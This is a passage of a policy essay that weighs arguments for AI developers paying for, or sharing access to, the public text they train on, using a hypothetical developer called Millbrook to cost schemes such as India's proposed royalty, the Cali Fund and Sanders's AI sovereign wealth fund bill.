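A student who borrows a thousand novels from a library and then writes one of her own owes their authors nothing for what she learned. Developers say that training is the same kind of learning. The philosopher Shoemaker (2024) takes a similar view in a paper that doubts whether training image generators is theft. According to Bozenhard's *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), the paper argues that models hold statistical patterns instead of copies, and that artists have always learned from one another and imitated one another's styles.

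The doubts are sound to the extent that extracting patterns from a picture isn't theft, because art students do it too. But a use can be wrong without being theft, and Millbrook's learning differs from a student's in three ways. A student doesn't make a copy of a book by reading it, and she can't write ten thousand novels in a year. Nobody owns what she has learned, so she can teach it or take it to another employer, whereas Millbrook's model is a file that the company controls.

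The difference in ownership matters less than it seems to. A consultancy may pay two hundred analysts to read everything public about the copper trade and sell their report to one client. People don't ordinarily think the consultancy owes the original writers anything, even though the report is private property and the analysts did all the reading. If Millbrook owes more, the reason must be copying and scale.

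James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026) looks for a right that would limit AI training without restricting students. The first of its two arguments, as Bozenhard describes it, is that authors might have rights like a patent holder's, which cover the use of a work's content as well as the copying of its words. Such rights would normally forbid learning from a book without permission, which is absurd. McIntyre answers that a reader's freedom of thought outweighs them, but that an AI model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought to outweigh the author's right.

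McIntyre ends up doubting that authors have such strong rights, and he is right to. Another problem is that the consultancy's analysts have freedom of thought, so the argument would let a company do with enough analysts what it forbids the company to do by machine. People who use a model to work out a tax problem are also thinking, and their freedom should carry some weight.

McIntyre prefers his second argument, which compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery may ban cameras and still let visitors look at the paintings, and nobody thinks the ban restricts learning. A website owner may likewise keep out crawlers and admit people with browsers. This argument doesn't require anyone to own ideas, and it gives robots.txt moral force, though Desai and Riedl deny that it has legal force.

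Bozenhard objects that the right belongs to whoever owns the gallery. McIntyre expects artists to bargain with the owners, but few artists can. Meta has trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who depends on Instagram for customers must accept this or give up being seen. Bozenhard is correct about who holds the right, but that doesn't mean the right isn't real. The moderators of a small forum who block crawlers are using it as McIntyre describes. Under this right, Millbrook would be in the wrong for using pages whose owners had refused, but not for using most of the web, where nobody had said anything.

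### Answering for one's influences

Bozenhard's alternative starts from what he calls *inspirational responsibility*, the idea that artists have to answer for how they use other artists' work. People blame a plagiarist, praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey*, and may ask someone why he is reading a book of misogynistic jokes. An AI model can't give reasons or deserve blame, so nobody is responsible in this way for what it learns. Bozenhard thinks that practices such as giving credit depend on this responsibility, and that its absence is a reason to restrict AI training without restricting how people learn from the same work.

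He has found a real difference between a student and a model, but the same objection would apply to a search engine, which also goes through everyone's pages and can't be held responsible for it. Few people would ban search engines for that reason, because the company that runs one can be held responsible, as Millbrook can for its model. Bozenhard considers this reply and worries that responsibility would be spread across too many people. That worry is stronger for a volunteer project than for a company with a legal department and a list of what it downloaded.

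Bozenhard's argument better supports duties that developers have as people who can be held to account. Millbrook could say what it trained on, give credit where a model draws closely on one source, and explain why it used pages whose owners had refused permission. He leaves open what property right, if any, would follow from his view, and so far none does.

### Paying without a veto

If copyright fits training badly, unjust enrichment might fit better. This is the law on gains that someone can't fairly keep, and it applies even where nobody has broken a rule. A bank that pays $500 into the wrong account can get it back. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can charge a normal fee, although the patient never agreed to one.

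In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan extend this idea to training. They argue that copyright offers only extremes. If training infringes, court orders and damages could end the practice. If it is fair use, writers get nothing and may stop writing the text that models need. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose that developers pay writers roughly the price the two sides would have agreed on if they had been able to bargain. Writers could not refuse the use of their work. Lawyers call this protection by a *liability rule*, as opposed to a *property rule*, under which the owner can refuse.

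The difference matters a good deal when there are so many writers. Suppose Millbrook needs a collection of 10,000 poems that is worth $1 million to it, and each poet would be content with $50. Everyone gains if Millbrook pays them $500,000 in all. Under a property rule, it has to find all 10,000 poets, and any of them might hold out for $5,000. Under a liability rule, a court sets the price, and even a poet who hates the project has to accept $50.

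Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan add that writers would not need to prove which of their works a model had used, which is useful because developers disclose so little. Ordinary people as well as professionals could claim, and courts could apply the rule to foreign developers. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan don't claim that the rule solves everything. Their picture of copyright as all or nothing is also out of date, since Anthropic settled and went on building models, and several developers now buy licences.

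Their argument depends on the claim that writers did not give their work as a gift. That is true of most novelists, doubtful for the retired engineer who enjoys answering questions about boilers, and false for a Wikipedia editor. The mistaken bank payment also differs from training because the bank loses what the account holder gains, whereas a writer whose page Millbrook copied still has the page. The doctor is a closer comparison, since he gave time and skill, but he treated the patient for the patient's sake. The engineer spent his evening helping the person with the broken boiler, and would have done the same if Millbrook had never existed.

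An unjust enrichment claim also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that copyright scholars have focused on data collection and model outputs and neglected training, so an unjust enrichment claim could concern training alone. This is a clever answer, but a judge could easily say that Millbrook gained by copying, and that Congress has already decided who must pay for that.

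Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, instead propose that legislators create a *learnright*. This would give copyright holders the exclusive right to license their work for AI training, alongside their existing rights. They justify it by arguing that machines take in text quickly and cheaply, and they object that current policy favours mechanical processing over human reading. Under a learnright, the comparison with students would lose its force, because the law would deliberately treat people and machines differently, as it does pedestrians and lorries.

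A learnright is simpler than a court's estimate of a bargain that never took place, but it restores the owner's veto. A developer would need permission from millions of owners it can't find, and large companies could afford the search better than universities. The owner is often a publisher or website rather than the writer. Others propose a levy on training to avoid these problems. The public would receive nothing for algebra under a learnright or unjust enrichment, and neither claim would apply if Millbrook had bought all its text from willing writers.

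### Taking part in a scheme

The principle of *fair play* is a broader philosophical argument for repaying benefits. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls held that when people maintain a cooperative scheme by each accepting a burden, anyone who enjoys the benefits owes a fair share of the effort. For example, if neighbors take turns clearing snow from their lane, a household that uses the lane should take a turn too.

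Nozick attacked the fair play principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined that your 364 neighbours set up a public address system and each spend one day a year playing records and telling stories over it. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, because people can't create a debt by handing out benefits that nobody asked for. He made the same point with the example of someone who throws books into other people's houses and then demands payment.

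His objection doesn't help Millbrook much, because Millbrook deliberately collected Wikipedia's pages. It wrote programs to fetch them, ran the programs for months, and in some cases ignored a posted request that such programs stay away. The philosopher A. John Simmons later distinguished benefits that people merely receive from benefits that they accept, and thought that only accepted benefits could create duties of fair play. Millbrook accepted these benefits, since it sought them out.

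Fair play requires a scheme as well as acceptance. Wikipedia is a scheme, and so are many free software projects and question forums, because their members follow rules, correct mistakes and do dull work on the understanding that others will too. The web as a whole isn't a scheme. Bloggers, newspapers and advertisers don't restrain themselves for one another's sake, so there is no shared burden for Millbrook to avoid.

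A scheme's rules determine what its members owe. Wikipedia invites the world to read without editing, so a schoolboy who copies out a date has done nothing unfair. Millbrook's fair share would be larger and include respecting the licence and paying for the traffic its crawlers cause. If it earns a great deal from the project, it ought perhaps to help with the upkeep, just as a haulage company that uses the lane all day should clear more snow than a pensioner. Millbrook does have this duty because of where the text came from, but it owes it only to the people who maintain these projects, as with the duty to keep licence terms under Locke.

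### Benefits that nobody pays for

The American legal scholar Mark Lemley, who has also represented AI companies in copyright suits, thinks people worry too much about free riding. In *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* (2005), he pointed out that someone who plants flowers in a front garden can't bill the passers-by who enjoy them. Economists call such benefits *spillovers*, and they are common. Lemley argued that creators need enough income to cover their costs and make the work worthwhile, but that giving them the full value of what they create would hamper everyone who builds on it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

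On this view, whether Millbrook has done wrong depends on whether the writers can carry on, not on the mere fact that it profits from their pages. Looking at a gardener's flowers doesn't harm the gardener, but a newspaper may close if its readers get the news from a chatbot instead. Lemley's test thus supports payment for text that people write for pay, but not for text that they would write anyway. It doesn't account for forums like Stack Overflow, where members don't write for money but have still been posting less.

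Lemley's argument also applies to Millbrook. If uncollected benefits are normal and useful, so are the benefits that Millbrook's rivals get from its answers.

### When rivals learn from Millbrook

Developers take a stricter view of the use of their own output. OpenAI's terms of use have long forbidden customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic's terms bar customers from using its services to train competing models. These terms are aimed at *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

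The complaints sound hypocritical to writers whose work these companies copied without asking. Developers can still point to real differences. A customer who opens an account agrees to the terms, whereas someone who opens a web page may never have seen any. Opening fraudulent accounts involves lying, and a company can object to being lied to whatever it did itself. Brinsa notes that in Ross's case, the Third Circuit thought the company's attempts to get access to Westlaw under false pretences counted against it, if good faith matters at all. Developers also warn that copied models may lack the safeguards of the originals, though that objection is based on harm.

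Those differences don't cover everything. American copyright law requires a human author, so a developer probably owns no copyright in its model's answers that it could enforce against someone who never agreed to its terms. Newspapers have terms that forbid training too, and some ask readers to agree as plainly as Millbrook does. Millbrook also can't object simply because distillation produces a competitor, since its own model competes with the forums and news sites whose pages it copied.

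Keeping the weights secret is easier to defend. A novelist who learned from published books may keep her drafts private, and Millbrook can say that it learned from what people published and lets anyone learn from what it publishes. That defence commits it to letting rivals learn from answers they find in public. If Millbrook trains on pages whose owners forbade it while enforcing its own ban on training, it has no principle that justifies both.

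The inconsistency doesn't by itself create a debt, because Millbrook could resolve it in two ways. It could accept that authors may set conditions on training, and then it would owe something to those whose conditions it ignored. Or it could stop objecting when Larkfield trains on its published answers, and then it would owe authors nothing on this ground. Authors might still gain a little from cheaper models, but most of the benefit would go to Larkfield.

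## Work out a payment

If Millbrook accepts that it owes money for what it trained on, somebody still has to decide which companies pay, what the charge is based on, how high it is, and who receives the money. For the calculations that follow, suppose Millbrook has grown and now takes in $40 billion a year, with $8 billion in profit after tax. Its shares are worth $1 trillion, or 125 times its annual profit, because investors expect it to earn far more later.

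### Who pays

A government could charge the company that trains a model or the company that sells services built on it. An essay in Bot Populi argues for charging the seller. When a company copies web pages to train a model, nobody knows what the model will earn, and nobody can trace later earnings to particular pages. Once a company sells a service, its revenue can be measured. Charging sellers also spares university researchers and people who publish open models, since they sell nothing.

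Suppose Larkfield publishes its weights for free and a software company builds a $3 billion business on them. A charge on training would make Larkfield pay even though it earned nothing, while a charge on sales would fall on the software company, which never copied a web page. If whoever benefits owes the debt, as left-libertarians think, the software company should pay. But an author who objects to the copying itself has a complaint against Larkfield, however little it earned.

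### Charging for data

Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues (2020), in *Big data justice*, argue that developers should pay for heavy use of public data. Their opponents say that public data should be free because it is plentiful and using it doesn't spoil it. Spiekermann and colleagues reply that free use promotes unwanted inequality, and that contributors could not have foreseen that their information would train AI systems. They propose a progressive data-use tax, which takes proportionately more from the heaviest users.

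The argument from inequality is plausible. A village school and Millbrook can both download the same archive of the web, but only Millbrook has the computers to train a model on it. The gap would be nearly as wide if Millbrook had bought its text, though, so the argument is mostly about wealth.

The argument from unforeseen uses does depend on where the text came from. It fits a forum post from 2009 much better than one from last week, because people who post now know what developers do with public text. The argument also works only if contributors would have set different terms had they known, because surprise alone doesn't create a debt. A man who leaves a chair on the pavement for anyone to take can't demand money when the taker sells it as an antique. Newspapers probably would have set different terms, while the retired engineer who explains boilers might not have minded.

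Suppose the first terabyte of text is free, each of the next nine costs $10 million, and each one after that costs $50 million. If Millbrook trained on 20 terabytes, it would owe $90 million plus $500 million, or $590 million. A university that used one terabyte would owe nothing. Under a flat rate that raised the same sum from Millbrook, the university would owe $29.5 million.

But Millbrook could filter its collection down to the best 10 terabytes, train on them twice, and cut the bill to $90 million with little loss of quality. Vipra's data rent has the same weakness. The tax is also the same for a terabyte of repeated advertisements as for a terabyte of encyclopaedias, so it doesn't reflect how much a company gained from the data.

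### Charging a share of revenue

India has the most developed plan for a charge on revenue. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), proposes letting developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, in return for a royalty. Copyright holders could not refuse. The plan would write into statute the liability rule that Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want.

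A single non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies, one for each class of work. Writers and artists who don't belong to a society could still claim by registering their works. The committee rejected the European approach, in which owners may opt out, because small creators often don't know about it and can't check whether developers obey. It also rejected free training, which most technology companies wanted, and voluntary licences, which the content industry unanimously wanted. The technology association Nasscom dissented and asked for free training with a right to opt out.

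The royalty would be a fixed percentage of a company's gross worldwide revenue, due only once it sells the product, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025). BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that the plan includes retrospective royalties. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it, but nobody has set one yet. Each percentage point would cost Millbrook $400 million a year, or 5% of its profit. A rival losing money would also have to pay.

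Charging a percentage of global revenue works badly if many countries do it. If fifty countries each took 1%, Millbrook would owe $20 billion, two and a half times its profit. Takshashila (2026), an Indian think tank, also expects the charge to drive Indian start-ups abroad. India could avoid most of these problems by charging only for sales in India. If those made up 5% of Millbrook's revenue, each percentage point of the charge would raise $20 million.

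The plan has since stalled. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not prepared its second paper, promised for February. In July, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court had refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while ANI's lawsuit continued. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge provisionally found OpenAI's training to be fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. He thought that developers couldn't afford licences from many separate sources, a problem that a single national licence would solve. But if training is already lawful, Parliament would have to make companies pay for something they may do for free.

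### A precedent from genetics

Companies that develop medicines and seeds face a similar demand. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free databases, and companies use them to make products. LSE's *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* describes firms profiting from the genetic heritage of species-rich countries without having to share the returns. In 2024 the governments that belong to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity set up the Cali Fund to collect a share.

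The rates are 1% of annual profit or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever the company chooses, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026). Companies are expected to pay only if they meet two of three tests, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases pay nothing. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The president of the treaty's October 2026 conference kept those rates in a draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*.

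At these rates Millbrook would pay $80 million on its profit or $40 million on its revenue, so it would choose revenue. Any company that keeps more than a tenth of its revenue as profit pays less by choosing revenue, and one that makes no profit can pay nothing by choosing profit. If Millbrook sold a tool for designing proteins from these sequences, it would already be in the fund's scope, because the guide lists services that use AI.

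Payment is voluntary, and hardly anyone pays. By 20 October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085 from three companies, although its designers had spoken of a billion dollars a year, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). One policy analyst told reporters that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Firms also worry about paying twice, once to the fund and again under a national law. Millbrook's $40 million would be more than five thousand times what the fund had collected, but Millbrook would have the same reason as everyone else not to contribute.

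The comparison with common knowledge is close but imperfect. The treaty recognises each state's sovereign rights over its natural resources, so a government can demand something in return for their use, but no government has such rights over common knowledge such as algebra. Local communities also look after the forests that the sequences come from, so their claim is like that of Wikipedia's editors, who maintain something others use. The precedent therefore supports paying people for upkeep better than it supports paying everyone a dividend.

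### Charging profit that nobody can explain

Vincent (2026) would assume that a very capable and profitable AI system gets much of its value from public data, and would tax the company's *rent*, the profit beyond what investors needed to earn. The government would presume that half of the rent came from public data, and the company could lower that share by showing where its data came from.

To work out a payment, Millbrook would list its sources, prove that it had obtained them fairly, and record how heavily it used each one in training. It would also run experiments that varied the mix of training data to find out which sources produced which abilities. Independent auditors would check the evidence. Text written by another model would carry the obligations attached to that model's training data, so developers could not avoid them by training on generated text.

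Suppose investors put $50 billion into Millbrook and could have earned 10% elsewhere. Then $5 billion of its $8 billion profit is a normal return and $3 billion is rent. The government presumes that $1.5 billion came from common knowledge. If Millbrook documents half of its data, that amount falls to $750 million. Vincent's post doesn't give a tax rate. If the rate were 40%, Millbrook would pay $600 million without the documents and $300 million with them.

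This is an ingenious way to encourage disclosure, because keeping its data secret would cost Millbrook $300 million a year. Millbrook could also lower the tax by giving something back, such as model weights, useful data or money for Wikipedia.

The presumption itself is harder to defend. Vincent would require more explanation for more capable systems because they supposedly draw more heavily on the commons. But in Kaplan's figures, the gains between successive Claude models came from later training. Vincent concedes that attribution will always be imperfect and treats the 50% as a placeholder. The Shapley sums showed that there is no true percentage for an auditor to find, so the 50% is a legal convention, like the rule that a driver who hits the car in front is at fault unless he shows otherwise.

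Millbrook's extra $3 billion might come from scarce chips rather than the text. Millbrook should be able to rebut the presumption by proving that or by producing licences.

### Paying in shares

*Equity* is part ownership of a company, which brings a share of its future profits. In the summer of 2021 someone at Anthropic circulated a memo that proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company, in which the people who supplied its data would hold shares. The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz*, and notes in its margins show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the proposal seriously. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a group that designs new forms of property, takes up the idea and calls it "data equity".

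According to RadicalxChange, no company has done it because a developer that gave away shares would be competing against others that train on the same text for free. Writers could demand better terms together, but antitrust law makes that risky. RadicalxChange wants a narrow exemption, like the one American farm cooperatives received in 1922, with binding arbitration if talks fail.

Suppose a writers' group won 2% of Millbrook's shares for 100 million members. The shares would be worth $20 billion, or $200 per member. If the members kept them and Millbrook paid out all its profit, each would receive $1.60 a year. Each member's stake is worth so much more than the yearly payment because its price includes future profits that Millbrook may never make.

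The group would then have to divide the shares. RadicalxChange cites a paper by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez, who would base the division on the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources and on the measured relation between data and performance. If forum posts made up a tenth of the mixture, forum members might get a tenth of the shares. This is workable and avoids pricing every page. But measuring how much a model improves with more data doesn't show what it would be worth with none, so the parties would still have to bargain over the size of the whole award.

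"Public equity" would give society as a whole a stake. RadicalxChange suggests that Millbrook name a price for its best model, pay a yearly fee on that price, and let the government buy the model for the same amount. If the fee were 2%, a declared price of $200 billion would cost Millbrook $4 billion a year. Declaring $50 billion would cut the fee to $1 billion but let the government buy the model for a quarter of its value. Taiwan used a similar rule for land from 1954 to 1977. Unless the government is ready to spend the $50 billion, Millbrook can safely declare a low price. The government would also have to buy quickly, since the model may be out of date within a year.

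### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. His office describes it, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, as a way to give the public half ownership of the largest American AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares within 90 days.

The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, other AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to the official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies that reached the threshold later would owe the tax once they did. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the bill counts a model as an AI service only if its developer trained it with more than a set amount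 of computing power, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year. A company that failed to hand over the shares would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the tax. Other rules would stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving their legal home abroad.

Large AI companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The two resulting companies could not own each other, lend to each other or share directors. Without this rule, the public might end up holding half of a shopping website along with its AI division.

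The shares would go into a fund run by a commission of seven, with no more than four from one party. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's own solvency. Each year the fund would pay 5% of its market value to the Treasury, for direct payments to Americans and needs such as health care, education and housing.

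American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the tax can't come out of existing shares, so companies would presumably issue new ones. If Millbrook has a billion shares worth $1,000 each, it has to issue another billion for the fund to own half, and each share is then worth $500. Issuing half a billion would give the fund only a third. The summary describes the tax as half of all outstanding shares, which could mean either amount, though Sanders plainly intends the public to own half.

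Much of the bill has little to do with Sanders's argument for it, that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. A firm that builds data centres and has never trained a model would give up half its shares, just as Millbrook would. A developer that trained on the whole web but had receipts of $199 million would give up nothing. Because the bill uses gross receipts, which Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls a savvy move by Sanders, a company could owe half its shares while making a loss. These rules suit a law about wealth and power, but a charge for using common knowledge would have to depend on a company's use of that knowledge in training.

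Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It also reported that some people in the industry support letting the public benefit from AI profits.

### A dividend three times the profit

The fund's half of Millbrook is worth $500 billion, and 5% of that is $25 billion a year. Even if Millbrook paid out its whole $8 billion profit, the fund would get $4 billion. The other $21 billion would have to come from selling shares.

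The fund would therefore sell about 4.2% of its Millbrook shares every year. If Millbrook's price and profit stayed the same, after ten years the fund would have 65% of its shares left and own about a third of the company instead of half. The yearly payment would fall from $25 billion to about $16 billion. If the price and profit doubled together over that time, the payment would be about $33 billion, but the fund would have sold just as many shares. The fund could pay 5% and keep its half only if profit grew much faster than the price.

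So the dividend would come mostly from other investors' money. This is legitimate, since people who retire on their savings also sell shares to live on. But investors would buy the shares only as long as they expected Millbrook to prosper, and the price might fall if the fund sold shares in every large AI company at once. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would lose no money that it had put in, but if AI shares fell by half, everyone's payment would fall by half too.

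Sanders's national figures are arithmetically correct. He values the fund at $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Any money the Treasury spent on housing or health care would come out of the same $350 billion and make the cheques smaller. If all the companies had Millbrook's ratio of profit to price, their profits could cover at most $56 billion of the $350 billion.

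The bill's summary cites Alaska, whose oil fund paid every resident $1,000 in 2025. The Alaskan fund holds $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 for each American, so a $1,000 payment would use up a much larger share of it. Leddy also reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Alaska and Norway filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. DeHaven is right about this difference, because the US government owned the right to drill on public land before any oil company arrived but never owned the contents of the web.

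### Who gets the money

A payment can go to individuals or to things that many people use. After Governor Gavin Newsom proposed sharing the wealth from personal data with Californians, the California Data Dividends Working Group (2020) recommended a tax on companies that depend on data. It wanted to spend the money on public goods such as education and computing infrastructure, because one person's data is worth little until a company combines it with everyone else's. The group also feared that paying people by the value of their data would create new inequalities, and that a market in data would push poor people to sell their privacy.

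The small size of individual payments strengthens the case. If Millbrook paid a 1% royalty and a billion writers shared it, each would get 40 cents. The same $400 million would pay for nearly two years of the Wikimedia Foundation's work. The Bot Populi essay criticises India's plan because it sends money only to registered copyright holders, who wrote only part of the text. The essay also proposes funding libraries, open-access publishers, public broadcasters and publicly owned AI models.

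However, funding public goods is a poor remedy for a wrong done to a particular person. If a novelist objects that Millbrook used her book without asking, a payment to Wikipedia doesn't reasonably answer her objection. The essay accepts that ordinary licences may suit music and film better. Both kinds of payment can coexist, as long as Millbrook may deduct what it has already paid for a work.

The amounts in the table use the illustrative rates above. Each scheme appears with the argument that would best support it.

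| Scheme | What Millbrook would pay | Best supporting argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cali Fund rates | $40 million a year | Fair play: help maintain what you use |
| Progressive data-use tax | $590 million for each model | Uses that contributors couldn't foresee; inequality |
| India's royalty at 1% | $400 million a year | Unjust enrichment of copyright users |
| Vincent's tax at 40% | $300 million to $600 million a year | Left-libertarian rent |
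| Data equity at 2% | Shares worth $20 billion | Unjust enrichment, settled by bargaining |
| Self-priced model with a 2% fee | $4 billion a year | Left-libertarian rent, and the power of whoever controls the model |
| Sanders's bill | Shares worth $500 billion | Wealth and power |

The largest payments depend least on where the text came from. Locke supports none of these schemes in general, because he would have Millbrook compensate only the people it left worse off. The Catholic duty of common use could justify spending any of the money on people in need, but that duty depends on Millbrook's surplus, not its data. The left-libertarian claim fits Vincent's tax best. That claim came to at most $45 million for Millbrook's early copy of the web, a one-time sum about as large as one year's payment at the Cali Fund's rate. I find that scale the most credible for a debt to the public at large,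 with separate payments to authors who have legal claims.

### Objections

Millbrook can object that it already pays tax. If the American federal rate of 21% applies to all its profit, it earned about $10.1 billion before tax and paid $2.1 billion. Under Sanders's bill the fund would be entitled to half of the remaining $8 billion, which would raise the public's share to $6.1 billion, or about 60%. Whether that is double counting depends on what the payment is for. If every business owes something for inherited knowledge, as Alperovitz and Daly believe, ordinary tax is the natural way to collect it, and charging Millbrook again would count the same debt twice. A fee for the load on Wikipedia's servers would not, because a company pays corporation tax whether or not it uses them. One practical rule would follow the Cali Fund, which gives a company that has paid the full rate a certificate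 showing that it owes nothing further under that scheme for the year.

Millbrook can also point to what its users gain. If Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create held for Millbrook, its $8 billion profit would imply some $390 billion of benefit to other people. His figure is an average over half a century and may not fit AI, but the benefit is surely large. Under Nozick's version of Locke, all of it counts in Millbrook's favour. It counts for less against a complaint about the use of a particular person's work. A restaurant that takes vegetables from a neighbour's garden can't justify it by saying that the neighbour enjoys eating there, especially if she pays for her dinner. Some contributors also don't use chatbots, so the benefit to subscribers doesn't reach them.

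A serious objection to the larger schemes is that they would discourage investment. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and one becomes worth $16 billion, so the investors gain $6 billion. If a government takes half of the winner, they are left with $8 billion, a loss of $2 billion, and they don't invest next time. Each company would face the 50% tax only once, but investors in future companies would know it was coming. A royalty of 1% of revenue would reduce their return much less.

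In theory, a tax on rent avoids the problem because it leaves investors the return they needed. But an official who looked only at the winner would see that $1 billion had become $16 billion and call nearly all of it rent. The tax would have to allow for the nine failures, and few governments have done that well. American Action Forum also makes the wider complaint that a government in the boardroom would slow innovation, but this concerns control more than payment.

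Sanders's argument is most vulnerable to the objection that Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, would collect for what humanity made. Divided among all 8.1 billion people, his $350 billion would give each about $43. That is two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day, but only a modest dinner for two in New York. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion raised the same problem. Vincent thinks a single global fund is morally attractive but unlikely, and suggests national funds that share part of their income by treaty.

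Letting each country charge for sales within its borders would not solve this, because the money would go where the customers are. If Millbrook sold $40 million a year in Kenya, a 1% royalty would raise $400,000, less than one cent for each Kenyan. The treaty behind the Cali Fund has a draft formula for sharing money between countries that accounts for income and biodiversity, but the fund has almost no money to share. If Washington divided Millbrook's first $25 billion equally among everyone in the world, about $24 billion would go abroad. The summary of Sanders's bill has no provision for sending any of it to other countries.

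## Decide on access and control

Money divided among everyone in the world leaves each person with very little, but any number of people can use the same model if there is enough computing power to run it. Access could therefore be worth more to the public than a payment. Millbrook could offer anything from a free account to the model's weights.

### From a free account to the weights

The least Millbrook could offer is a free account with a daily limit. If 500 million people each asked five questions a day, and each answer cost a fifth of a cent, the accounts would cost Millbrook about $1.8 billion a year. Developers already offer free accounts to attract paying customers, and can withdraw the accounts at any time. Locke's and Aquinas's arguments require Millbrook only to answer people in desperate need, who may not have an account.

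Crowcroft and colleagues want everyone to have a civil right of access to AI models. They object that developers keep their most accurate models for subscribers, which lets people with money buy an advantage at school and at work. They also worry that subscribers will overtake people who spent years learning a skill, but wider access would make this problem worse, because everyone could then overtake those people.

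They expect free access to shrink as demand outgrows electricity and network capacity. In their estimate, 1.47 billion phones each send 60 requests a second, or 88 billion a second. This assumes every phone peaks at the same moment, and it leaves out the steep fall in the cost of AI. If capacity did run short, they suggest rationing it by rules from computer networking. One of these, max-min fairness, raises everyone's allowance equally until each user has what they asked for or nothing is left. Suppose Millbrook has 100 free answers left this hour, and a clinic wants 10, a school 30 and an advertising agency 200. The clinic and the school get all they asked for, and the agency gets the other 60. If Millbrook served whoever asked first, the agency might take all 100.

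Common use requires access at cost for people who need the model and can't pay full price, but Millbrook could argue about what counts as cost. Suppose it sells two trillion answers a year at two cents each, for a total revenue of $40 billion, and spends $12 billion a year developing new models. Each answer costs 0.2 cents to produce, or 0.8 cents with a share of the development included. A clinic that can't pay full price should pay 0.2 cents, since Millbrook would develop the models for its other customers anyway.

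If access worked as it does at a library, it would include people who aren't poor, because libraries don't ask readers to prove need. Crowcroft and colleagues think a model trained on public knowledge should be open to everyone in this way. But libraries buy most of their books, and no publisher has to give novels away because novelists learned from earlier novels. A city could likewise buy access for its residents. If 20,000 library users each asked ten questions a week, the city would pay about $21,000 a year at cost, or $208,000 at full price.

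Legal deposit is a better precedent for a duty on the company. In Britain and many other countries, publishers must give a national library a copy of what they publish. Millbrook could deposit each model when it stops selling it, and the library could run it for readers and historians. The precedent is imperfect because legal deposit covers published works, and Millbrook has never published its weights.

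Crowcroft and colleagues also classify AI as social infrastructure, like schools and public broadcasting. They define social infrastructure as something that supports basic social functions, relies on collective resources and creates obligations to provide it fairly. By including the obligation in the definition, they assume what they need to prove.

To find out whether a model has memorised a novel, or why it handles Swahili badly, researchers may have to examine its weights and training records as well as its answers. Millbrook could let them do this on its own computers, though this would take staff time and carry some risk of leaks. Leo XIV's call for independent checks supports giving this access, as does Bozenhard's view that people should answer for how they use other people's work. Access would also help writers, who can hardly prove a claim without seeing what Millbrook copied.

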